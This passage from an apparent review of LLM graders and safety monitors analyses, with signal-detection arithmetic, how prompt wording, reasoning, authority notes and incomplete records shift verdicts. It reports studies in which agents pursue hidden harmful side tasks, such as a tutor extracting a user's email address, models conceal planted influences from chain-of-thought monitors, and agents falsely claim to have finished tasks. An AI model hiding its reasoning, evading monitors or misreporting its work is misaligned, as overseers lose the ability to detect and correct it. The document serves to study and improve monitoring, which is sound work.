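| DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% | 92% | 78% |

Qwen's reasoning made the small grader much more lenient and all three stronger graders stricter, though it affected GPT-4o only slightly. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong graders can sometimes use reasoning as evidence, and Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. But Claude also rejected many more right answers, and its accuracy rose only because 77% of Qwen's answers were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%. DeepSeek is a better example of a grader that benefited, since its accuracy on an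 equal mix would have risen from 73% to 76%.

The reply format may explain some of this strictness. Qwen's reasoning can be openly doubtful. In one example, it switches between 1957 and 1958 as the year Toyota came to the United States. After reading that, a grader might well reply "uncertain" even if the answer is right.

DeepSeek's reasoning had a far worse effect. It raised acceptance of wrong answers by 51 to 76 percentage points in the four graders shown. Claude, one of the four, also accepted fewer right answers. The same graders separated right from wrong answers quite well when the reasoning was hidden, so lack of knowledge can't be the main cause. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is wrong, but they didn't test this directly.

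The size of the effect varies, even when the writer and grader stay the same. On another set of factual answers by Qwen3 8B, showing the reasoning raised the same model's acceptance of wrong answers only from 42% to 49%. The model also accepted 49% of these wrong answers when it judged them immediately after writing them. This gives no sign of additional self-attribution bias, though the test used a small model and simple questions.

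Accuracy can hide the problem, as the mathematics results show. Qwen3 8B answered 94% of a set of school problems correctly, so accepting every answer would have given a grader 94% accuracy. Showing the reasoning raised the model's accuracy as a grader from 75% to 95%, but the number of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 12 to 26 out of 30. On harder problems, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, the number of wrong answers it accepted rose from 37 to 59.

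Tu and colleagues also added four true but irrelevant sentences to Qwen's reasoning, on topics such as the Earth's orbit and the number of bones in a skeleton. When these sentences came at the beginning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek's fell from 24% to 1%. When they came at the end, GPT-4o's rate fell only to 39%. The answers themselves hadn't changed, and 45% of them were right, so DeepSeek rejected nearly all the right answers when the irrelevant sentences came first. A grader might, however, reasonably suspect that a writer who begins with irrelevant facts has malfunctioned.

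### Asking about the reasoning or the result

A developer can ask a grader about explained work in at least three ways:

- Is this reasoning sound?
- Was the task done?
- Solve it yourself, then compare.

The first question sets a different standard from the other two. An argument can proceed logically at every step and still reach a wrong answer if it starts from a false premise. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, the reasoning about a music video starts with the song on the wrong album, continues smoothly and ends with the wrong woman's name. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a right answer. A developer who only needs working code shouldn't ask whether the author's comment makes sense.

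Asking "Was the task done?" sets the right standard, but the grader can still take its verdict from the explanation. Tu and colleagues used this kind of prompt, asking whether the answer was correct, and the reasoning still had a large effect.

A grader that solves the task first has its own answer to compare the work with. The order matters because a grader given the task, the work and the explanation in one prompt has already read the explanation when it starts solving.

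No published experiment seems to compare all three instructions on the same work. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the third. Its graders assessed AI agents that used websites and desktop programs. In the first step, the grader saw only the task and the opening screenshot, and described how people usually do such a task. In the second, it read the record of the agent's actions with this description in the prompt. The table compares this two-step method with grading in one step.

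| Grader | Tasks | Failures caught, one step | Failures caught, two steps | Successes recognised, one step | Successes recognised, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Websites | 47% | 71% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Desktop programs | 63% | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 71% | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Desktop programs | 86% | 92% | 90% | 90% |

The extra step helped most where the grader was weakest. Taking a majority vote over several one-step verdicts raised Gemini's detection of failures on websites only from 47% to 48%. Andrade and colleagues got similar results with a different first prompt, as long as the two steps stayed separate.

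Some of the lost successes may not be mistakes by the grader. When the task is to buy the cheapest product of some kind, the benchmark's automatic check passes an agent that buys the first search result if that happens to be the cheapest. The two-step grader may fail the same agent for not comparing prices. This is too strict if the developer cares only about the purchase and not the method.

The better verdicts also helped an agent complete website tasks. Its success rate was 45% without feedback from the grader, 46% with feedback from one-step grading, and 54% with feedback from two-step grading. The agent and two-step grading together used 2.2 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for one-step grading.

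These graders approved too much work even though they never saw the agent's own words, so hiding the explanation doesn't guarantee a careful verdict. A series of sensible-looking actions can apparently persuade a grader by itself, and the grader may then write its own justification for passing the work.

Describing the usual procedure is also easier than solving the task. Solving it would give the grader a more precise comparison, but only if its solution is right. Lin's graders needed the official answer most on exam questions they couldn't solve themselves. A grader that makes the same mistake as the author will pass the work with more confidence than if it hadn't tried to solve the task.

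### Relying on an incomplete record

Developers sometimes give a grader a reference record that seems to make checking unnecessary. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when such a record has gaps. They used internet standards, whose publisher keeps an exact list of which documents have replaced which, and asked the graders to spot answers that cited a replaced document.

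Each grader saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old document and the newer one. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence in the abstracts that said the newer document replaced the old one, so the grader usually had to infer this. Some prompts also included a line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from this record, which then listed those 24 old documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 bad citations each grader caught, counting only those it objected to for the right reason.

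| Grader | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the damaged record, all four graders missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. A simple program that looked up each document in that record would have caught none of the 24, and Gemini with the record did hardly better. With a complete record, the graders caught 47 or 48 of the 48 bad citations, so a developer who tested only with a complete record would not have noticed this failure.

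Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" made little difference, although the new wording was true. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the graders again caught most of the replaced documents that the record had caused them to miss, but false alarms also returned. The false alarms were among 48 older documents that newer documents had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of them replaced when it saw only the texts, none when it also had the record, and eight again when the warning was added. Gemini's count went from six to none and back to six.

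Shah and colleagues suggest that the graders switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two. They argue that a grader that weighed both would have no reason to raise more false alarms after the warning. But it would, because an incomplete record is weaker evidence that a document is still in force. A record that omits half of all replacements lists every current document as in force, along with half of the replaced ones. An "in force" entry should therefore only halve the odds that a document has been replaced, so the grader should decide most cases from the texts. The warning didn't specify how much was missing, but going back to the texts was sensible, even though it led to some false alarms.

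Most of the missed citations passed without comment, which could mean that the grader never noticed a conflict or had no way to report one. In a follow-up, Shah and colleagues let the graders report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, but the other graders did so in at most three. The original output format had kept Gemini, at least, from reporting conflicts that a developer would want to know about.

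The numbers are small, and the results depend on which replacements are missing. A second random selection of 24, half of which were also in the first, produced a similar drop for every grader. But in an earlier pilot, Claude lost only one of the 11 catches it had made from the texts.

### When an explanation backfires

Explanations don't always make an evaluator more lenient. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each juror decided the case once with only the background and evidence, and once with a defendant's statement of about 15 sentences added. The defendant tried to justify the act, expressed remorse or appealed for sympathy.

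For most models, 70% to 80% of decisions stayed the same. When Wu scored the verdicts by the seriousness of the crime, 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a more serious verdict in 13.7% of decisions and a less serious one in 7.9%. For some models the two shares were almost equal, such as 9.0% and 8.8% for GPT-5.5. One juror played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 convicted a defendant it had otherwise acquitted, because inconsistencies in the statement made the defendant less believable.

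This is good evidence against the idea that models favour anyone who offers a fluent defence. It also fits with Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepting fewer answers after reading Qwen's reasoning. Although 70% to 80% of verdicts stayed the same, a change in the other 20% to 30% would be a serious problem for most graders. Wu's main results include no baseline from repeated runs, so some of the changes may be noise.

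The comparison with ordinary grading is also loose. A defendant has an obvious reason to lie, so their statement invites suspicion that a comment in a program doesn't. The statement can also add evidence, such as a claim of self-defence or an admission. Because the cases were deliberately controversial, they have no agreed correct verdicts from which to calculate *W* and *R*.

### Detecting rationalised reasoning

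An explanation can misrepresent what happened or why. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that unfaithful reasoning from AI agents can make graders approve more failed work, and that warnings only partly help. It would therefore be useful to detect rationalisation, in which a model justifies an answer it chose for another reason.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, compared two ways of doing this. Three small open models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as an expert's suggestion. When a model chose the hinted option, the task was to determine whether it would have done so without the hint. The researchers knew the answer because they had also asked each question without the hint. Models rarely switched to an option other than the hinted one, so random changes probably account for few of the switches to the hinted option.

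In the first approach, GPT-5-nano read the question, the hint, the model's reasoning and its answer. In the second, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They tested both on cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

Using only activations from before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text. They did better with activations from the end of the reasoning, although the advantage was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B than for the other two models. A separate probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen3 8B on one set of questions, it was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to 25% (chance) in the middle and 95% at the end. This suggests the model returned to the hint as it settled on an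 answer, even though the written reasoning gave no sign of it.

GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger model reading the same explanations might match the probes. Probes also need access to the model's internals and many labelled examples, and these probes have been tested only on multiple-choice questions with planted hints. A developer without that access can remove the suspected influence and rerun the question, which is how Mirtaheri and Belkin got their labels.

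## Monitor instructions and the balance of misses and false alarms

New instructions can make a monitor both catch more misbehaviour and raise more false alarms. The developer then needs to know whether the monitor has become better at telling misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour or only flags more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two.

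Suppose every transcript looks suspicious to the monitor to some degree. Bad transcripts look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The monitor flags whatever exceeds its threshold. An instruction such as "err on the side of blocking" lowers the threshold, which adds both correct flags and false alarms. An instruction that explains what misbehaviour looks like might instead move the two groups further apart. The distance between them is

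d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of bad transcripts flagged, or one minus the miss rate. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A monitor that flags good and bad transcripts equally often has a d′ of zero. The threshold is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)],

and a lower *c* means that the monitor flags more readily.

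Consider two prompts for a monitor that reads 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them bad:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts caught | 70 (70%) | 85 (85%) |
| False alarms | 999 (1%) | 4,995 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| d′ | 2.85 | 2.68 |
| *c* | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Prompt B catches more bad transcripts because it makes the monitor quicker to flag, but the monitor is slightly worse at telling bad transcripts from good ones under B. If the developer could lower A's threshold until its false-alarm rate was also 5%, A would catch about 89 bad transcripts. But with only 100 bad transcripts, such a small difference in d′ could easily be due to chance.

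B may still be the better choice. It makes 15 more catches but raises 3,996 more false alarms, or about 266 for each extra catch, so it is worth using if a miss does more than about 266 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Misbehaviour may be much rarer than one transcript in 1,000. According to the news site SecurityBrief, OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. Even if all 1,000 had been false, the false alarm rate at that level would be at most 0.01%. Prompt A would have raised at least 100,000 false alarms on the same traffic.

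### Whether wording changes the threshold or the discrimination

Some of the effects in earlier sections fit this scheme. A tendency to answer "yes" is a shifted threshold, while self-attribution bias also made GPT-5 worse at telling good patches from bad ones.

The largest experiment on this question concerns refusals rather than monitoring. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt and counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. The average *c* was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering *c* from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from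 about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in the threshold but only 8% in d′. More specific instructions made models refuse more without reliably improving their discrimination. The three strongest models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so these results mostly describe ten open models.

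*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' judgments of texts. Changes meant to affect the threshold did so in all 14 usable comparisons but reliably changed d′ in only three.

The same paper tested the effect of stating in the prompt how common something is. A monitor told that one transcript in 1,000 is bad should flag transcripts less readily, by an amount that probability theory specifies. Models that had only learned to predict text moved by 6% to 51% of the correct amount. In five of six model families, further training turned this underreaction into an overreaction. The size of the overreaction depended on the model and the wording, so a developer who adds a base rate to a monitor's prompt has to measure the effect.

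### Bare verdicts, quoted evidence and examples

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. The benchmark has 3,010 samples, in pairs of one bad and one benign response to the same task. The bad responses cover safety violations, sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer because of a misleading cue) and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored).

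The paper gives results for four of the models under three prompts. The first asks for only a verdict. The second also asks for categories, severity levels and exact quotations as evidence. The third adds labelled examples to the first. The table shows the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the d′ calculated from them.

| Monitor | Bare verdict | Quoted evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% / 0.83 | 25% / 50% / 0.67 | 18% / 48% / 0.97 |
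| DeepSeek V3 | 17% / 41% / 1.18 | 13% / 53% / 1.05 | 22% / 35% / 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% / 1.39 | 7% / 58% / 1.27 | 11% / 46% / 1.33 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30% / 39% / 0.80 | 20% / 36% / 1.20 | 30% / 29% / 1.08 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting "mainly shifts the operating point", meaning the balance between misses and false alarms. That describes the evidence prompt's effect on three of the four monitors well. They missed fewer bad transcripts, but their false alarm rates rose by 12 to 22 percentage points and d′ fell slightly. The drops in d′ are too small to show that the prompt made these monitors worse at telling good transcripts from bad, partly because the formula assumes that suspicion varies as much among good transcripts as among bad ones. If it doesn't, moving the threshold alone changes d′ a little.

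Qwen3 14B is a clear exception. Quoting evidence reduced both its misses and its false alarms, and the 0.40 gain in d′ is far too large to be due to chance with about 1,500 samples of each kind. Examples also reduced its false alarms by ten percentage points without adding misses.

The direction of a threshold shift is also hard to predict. Examples led GPT-4o-mini and Gemini to flag misbehaviour more often, but led DeepSeek and Qwen to flag it less often. With DeepSeek, the effect of the evidence prompt also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. It raised false alarms from 47% to 69% on safety violations, but on sycophancy it lowered them from 21% to 15% and increased misses.

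Combining the categories also hides an improvement on specification gaming, where the evidence prompt raised d′ for all four monitors by 0.26 to 0.44. The monitors still flagged 48% to 75% of the benign responses in that category, so none would be usable on ordinary traffic without a much higher threshold.

The evidence prompt increased false alarms even though it tells the monitor to be "conservative" and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence is insufficient. Two other features of the prompt may explain this, though the paper tests neither explanation. The prompt asks about "misbehavior-driven features" as well as misbehaviour, which is a broader and vaguer standard. Its output format also puts the verdict before the quotations, so a monitor that doesn't reason first gives a verdict and then looks for quotations to support it.

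Some of the flags counted as false alarms may also be correct. For harmful questions, the benchmark treats the reply that human raters preferred as benign, even if both replies were harmful.

### Telling a model to look for hints

An instruction to look for something can suggest that there is something to find. Mehta (2026) tested this in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* with models answering multiple-choice questions rather than monitoring anyone. Some questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a tag marking it as verified. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time. When the prompt told them to check for hints and state any they noticed, they mentioned it every time in the main experiment, and 85% to 90% of the time in a follow-up with more kinds of hint.

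Mehta then gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hints. The models reported a hint in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%). Together with the hit rates from the follow-up, this false alarm rate gives a d′ of only about 0.7.

The 68.2% figure is probably too high. A program counted any response containing words such as "hint", "notice" or "observe" as a report, so it would count "I don't notice any hints". An instruction to look for hints naturally leads careful models to write such denials. Nobody checked the program's decisions by hand, but reading the 150 responses would show how many denials there were.

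The experiment also didn't test hint-free questions without the instruction, so the baseline has a hit rate but no false alarm rate. Without that rate, we can't calculate whether the instruction changed the models' discrimination or only their readiness to report. Even so, the result is a useful warning against testing a monitor's prompt only on bad cases, since the instruction looked perfect on those.

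In another follow-up, the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2% when the models were instructed to look for hints. The questions differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of the increase.

### A prompt that warns against both errors

Some developers try to balance misses and false alarms through the wording of a monitor's instructions. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) printed the full prompt of a monitor that reads conversations between an AI tutor and a user in *Spilling the Beans*. They adapted it from the monitor prompt of SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent secretly pursues a second, harmful task.

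Several passages in the instructions encourage the monitor to flag conversations. They tell it that behaviour may be concerning even if no rule prohibits it, and ask it to imagine a supervisor discovering that it had let the conversation pass: "Would you be able to justify your decision?" Others discourage flagging by telling it that human reviewers have limited time, so "flagging every conversation is not an option", and that using tools or discussing sensitive topics isn't suspicious when relevant to the user's request.

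The imagined supervisor and the busy reviewers affect the monitor's threshold for flagging. But the prompt doesn't specify how many flags the reviewers can handle or how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so the monitor has to set the balance without this information. The remark about tools describes what benign behaviour looks like, so it could help the monitor distinguish it from misbehaviour.

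The prompt's best feature is that it asks for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. The developer can then set the threshold as a number and change it without rewording anything. If the score is a true probability *p*, the developer should flag a transcript when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*),

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If a miss is 99 times as costly, the right threshold is 1%.

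But the prompt gives the score two conflicting meanings. It describes the score as the probability of inappropriate behaviour, and also says that 50 means the monitor has no idea. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that has learned nothing from the text should answer 0.1 under the first meaning and 50 under the second.

The results give little reason to trust the scores. In one task, the tutor's hidden aim was to get the user's email address, and GPT-4.1, using this prompt, missed every case at every threshold tested from 10 to 80. In another, the tutor tried to get a suspicious link to the user, and lowering the threshold from 80 to 20 reduced misses only from 100% to 95%. The researchers chose tasks that were hard to detect and did not test any other wording, so the prompt's warnings may not have caused the misses.

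The prompt's standard for suspicion may explain some of the misses. It covers only sensitive information that is "being shared externally" or used in some other nefarious way. A tutor who asks for an address to send a reading list doesn't obviously do either. The prompt would need a different rule to count this request as suspicious, and pressing the monitor harder to avoid misses wouldn't change the rule.

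A tie-break, which tells the monitor how to answer when it is uncertain, is a simpler way to set the threshold in words. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used a monitor to decide whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a planted cue. They instructed the monitor to answer no when uncertain, which makes the measure deliberately cautious about crediting the model with acknowledging the cue. The first stage of Claude Code's monitor has a tie-break in the other direction.

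The threshold and d′ can also change together, as they did in that monitor. Adding its second stage, which reasons before answering, reduced false alarms but increased misses, and the published error rates imply that d′ rose from 2.88 to 3.61. There were few real cases of misbehaviour, but Anthropic also tested 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders, on which misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. With the same false alarm rates, d′ rises from 3.47 to 4.23, nearly the same gain. The full system therefore has a higher threshold for calling something dangerous and is also better at recognising danger. The reasoning is the most likely cause, although the final instruction changed at the same time.

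In most of the remaining misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

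### When the text doesn't show the problem

A monitor can't find evidence that isn't in the text, however its instructions are worded. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested this by nudging seven reasoning models towards particular answers. In an everyday choice between two products, for example, the user might mention in passing that one company had been criticised for its labour practices. In the hard multiple-choice questions, the nudge was a set of worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position. In the explicit version of each task, the prompt included an instruction to act on the nudge and hide having done so.

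The monitor read the model's reasoning and had to decide whether the nudge had influenced the answer. It had an easy job in one respect, because its prompt named the nudge. To check that the results didn't depend on one monitor, Duzan and Stickland ran the original prompt on two other models and tried two other prompts on GPT-5. One gave no criteria and asked the monitor to work out how the model had reached its answer. The other asked it to quote every relevant passage first and then judge from the quotations alone. These are the shares of changed answers in which each monitor detected the nudge:

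| Monitor | Everyday choices, implicit | Hard questions, implicit | Coding, implicit | Coding, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original prompt | 16% | 19% | 93% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original prompt | 13% | 14% | 95% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, original prompt | 13% | 20% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-5, no criteria | 23% | 19% | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-5, quotations first | 4% | 18% | 79% | 44% |
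| At least one of the five | 27% | 21% | 95% | 96% |

Individual monitors' detection rates ranged from 4% to 23% on everyday choices and from 14% to 20% on hard questions. All five monitors combined caught only 27% and 21%, respectively. The combination would have done much better if each monitor had overlooked different evidence.

Wording mattered most where the reasoning showed the influence. In the explicit coding task, GPT-5's detection rate was 94%, 65% or 44%, depending on the prompt. Under the original prompt, choosing a programming library because the user asked for it counts as influence. Under the quotation prompt, the monitor looks for passages related to the nudge, so it may miss a model that simply writes that it is using the requested library.

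Asking for quotations made GPT-5 less likely to report influence in all six combinations of task and version that the researchers rescored, but made three of Yang and colleagues' four monitors more suspicious. Both the tasks and the instructions were very different. GPT-5 had to find its quotations first and answer "no" if there were none.

The published false alarm rates cover only the original prompt. On everyday choices, that prompt flagged 2.9% of cases in which the nudge was present but the answer stayed the same, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. Without false alarm rates for the other two prompts, we can't tell whether 4% and 23% reflect different thresholds or different discrimination.

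Some of the apparent misses may also be answers that changed at random. A product choice qualified for the study if the model made it in at least four of five runs without a nudge, so some answers would have changed anyway. If a third of the changes were random and no monitor flagged them, the combined detection rate on everyday choices would rise from 27% to about 40%, and most of the influence would still go undetected.

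Detection also depended heavily on what the monitored model wrote. When a developer instructed the model to focus on practical factors such as price, detection on everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, although the nudge changed almost as many answers as before. When the model had to trace a long chain of company ownership to connect a product with the criticism, its reasoning included the connection more often. On the nudges that could take this form, detection by the same monitor rose from 12% to 51%.

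A monitor can also fail when the text contains useful clues. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether language models could recognise agents that falsely claimed to have completed a task. Across five models and five prompts, no combination scored an AUROC above 0.65 (a d′ of about 0.5) on the benchmark tau2-bench. A simple classifier that looked only at which words appeared scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. The language models apparently relied on the agent's confident closing message. The classifier was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, so it might do worse elsewhere. For high-stakes tasks, the paper recommends checking directly whether the agent made the changes it claimed.

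## Prompt designs that reduce framing effects, and what they cost

A robust prompt has to meet four demands, of which the first two are the stability and responsiveness described earlier:

- The verdict stays the same when only the presentation changes.
- The verdict changes when the standard changes in a way that matters for the work.
- The evaluator keeps claims apart from evidence, so "the fix is complete" is something to check.
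- The evaluator gives outside information as much weight as its reliability deserves.

Telling an evaluator to ignore everything except the work protects it from false claims but also discards true ones. Suppose a grader is right 80% of the time on its own and a reviewer is right 90% of the time. A grader that ignores the reviewer stays at 80%, while one that copied the reviewer would reach 90%. In code grading, *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that accuracy rose sharply when a cue agreed with the correct verdict and fell sharply when it conflicted, so a grader that ignored all cues would avoid the drop but lose the gain.

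### Four remedies for a misleading note

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the confident expert's note that always contradicted the grader's own verdict:

- **Guard instruction:** one added line warns that any earlier review or stated outcome may be unreliable or adversarial, and tells the grader not to defer to it.
- **Cited evidence:** the grader works out the requirements itself, cites something it observed for each one, and passes the work only if every requirement has such support.
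- **Learned skill:** the prompt includes a page of advice on checking work, distilled from the grader's past runs.
- **Second-pass check:** another call, without tools, reviews each FAIL verdict and overturns it if it cites no specific observed failure.

The last column below applies the flip rates to a grader that is right 80% of the time and always receives a contrary note. Without a remedy, the grader loses 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 points of accuracy from correct verdicts that flip and gains 0.2 × 30 = 6.0 from wrong ones that flip, a net loss of 8.4 points.

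| Remedy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −8.4 |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | −1.6 |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% | −9.0 |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | −3.8 |
| Second-pass check | 16% | 29% | −7.0 |

The guard instruction is the cheapest remedy and works best. Requiring cited evidence makes this grader slightly worse than using no remedy, because it prevents more corrections than errors. That fits the earlier finding that Sonnet usually has the right evidence and then reinterprets it. The second-pass check probably fails for a similar reason, since a grader that defers can usually cite some debatable detail. The check also can't help when a note leads the grader to pass bad work.

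The guard is less attractive if the notes are usually right. Suppose, as in the earlier break-even estimate, that they come from an independent reviewer who is right with probability *a*. The change in accuracy is then

0.2 × *a* × (helpful flip rate) − 0.8 × (1 − *a*) × (harmful flip rate).

When the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the notes add 4.0 points without the guard and 1.8 with it. By this estimate, the guard is worth adding only if the reviewer is right less than about 74% of the time.

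These remedies might also do worse against a different cue. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the guard and the skill knowing the grader would face an authority cue. They say in their appendix that the skill names no specific cue, but it includes the instruction that "expert already reviewed this" is not evidence, which is very close to the wording of the note. The untreated rates are also uncertain. Sonnet's item counts in the main experiment give a harmful flip rate of 11%, so the 18% must come from a different way of pooling the results.

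Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for "calibration, not censorship", and that a grader should credit a stated verdict only when its own investigation confirms it. But a grader following this rule gives no weight to a reliable opinion about anything it can't check. Fully meeting the fourth demand requires knowing how often the source is right.

### Changing what the evaluator sees

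Other remedies change the material, the order of the steps or the number of questions. One of these, described earlier, is judging a pair of answers in both orders. The table lists five more.

| Remedy | Effect it addresses | Evidence on evaluators | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold sources, earlier verdicts and consequences | Deference, anchoring on earlier scores, leniency because of the stakes | Measured, though the effect of consequences is uncertain | Loses any useful information they contain |
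| Use a fresh context | Self-attribution bias, influence of earlier items | Measured for self-attribution | Repeats some processing |
| Ask both polarities | A lean towards "yes" or "no" | Contradictions measured, remedy only proposed | Two calls, plus a way to settle conflicts |
| Average over several wordings | Quirks of a single wording | Measured | Up to five calls |
| Record a verdict before revealing opinions | Deference | Only proposed, but a related method has results | An extra step |

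Withholding the remark is the surest of these designs, because a remark that isn't in the prompt can't influence the verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this with earlier scores in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight graders scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. When the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random earlier score below 4, seven of the eight graders gave lower scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

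The same problem appeared in a company's classification task with human labels. Earlier wrong labels flipped 10% of correct judgments and blocked 48% of the corrections the grader would otherwise have made. Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried asking the grader to reason step by step and telling it to disregard the extra information. Neither reduced the overall shift in the scoring test, which used one model and one task, but the instruction to disregard the information improved accuracy in the classification task.

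The graders tested by Marioriyad and colleagues rarely mentioned the labels that influenced them, so developers can't rely on finding the affected verdicts afterwards. But some context has to stay in the prompt, such as the user's messages, which a monitor needs to determine what the user has authorised.

In a fresh context, the work no longer appears to be the evaluator's own, and the graders tested by Khullar and colleagues showed little leniency towards their own code in that setting. Separate conversations also keep one item from affecting the next. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by Temkit in which positive or negative earlier turns shifted 12 models' judgments of the same item, mostly when the model was uncertain. It also cites a finding that documents get lower relevance scores when they follow highly relevant ones. Grading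 50 answers in one conversation is cheaper than using 50 separate conversations, but the scores aren't independent.

### Asking more than once

Asking a grader both whether the work is right and whether it is wrong makes contradictions visible. In the earlier example of two graders with opposite leans, averaging over the two questions gives each grader 500 acceptances out of 1,000. But 60 answers still have conflicting verdicts, and the developer has to send them to a person or decide them some other way.

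No published study seems to measure whether this makes graders more accurate. It could do harm if the model misreads the second question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better with "incorrect" than with "not correct" in the logic problems described earlier, so a developer should use a plain opposite word where one exists.

Averaging over several wordings has better evidence. Subasic and colleagues compared several ways of combining the scores from their five wordings. The figures are correlations with human scores:

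| Material | Usual prompt alone | Majority | Average | Consensus | Consensus, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers compared with a reference (UPHELD) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Dialogue (Topical-Chat) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Open-ended answers (LLM-Arena) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

"Consensus" means more than half of the wordings gave the same score. Subasic and colleagues recommend this method, but it apparently leaves out items with no consensus, which made up 41% of items on scales with more than two levels. Those are probably the hardest items, so leaving them out makes the method look better than it is. Among the methods that score every item, a simple average is the safest choice. It beat the usual prompt on all three sets, while the majority score did worse than the usual prompt on two.

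The gain may come from averaging several scores rather than from varying the wording. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one prompt. An average can also fall between whole scores, which may help it match human ratings.

Using five wordings takes up to five calls per item. To save money, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the consensus, and used the other wordings only when it predicted a mismatch. They estimate an average of two calls per item, but they assume the classifier lets 69% of all items stop after one call, when 69% is the share it recognises among items whose first verdict matches the consensus. On scales with more than two levels, the usual prompt matched the consensus only 44% of the time, and the classifier's error rates imply an average of about three calls.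 On yes/no questions, the usual prompt matched the consensus 95% of the time, so extra wordings add little.

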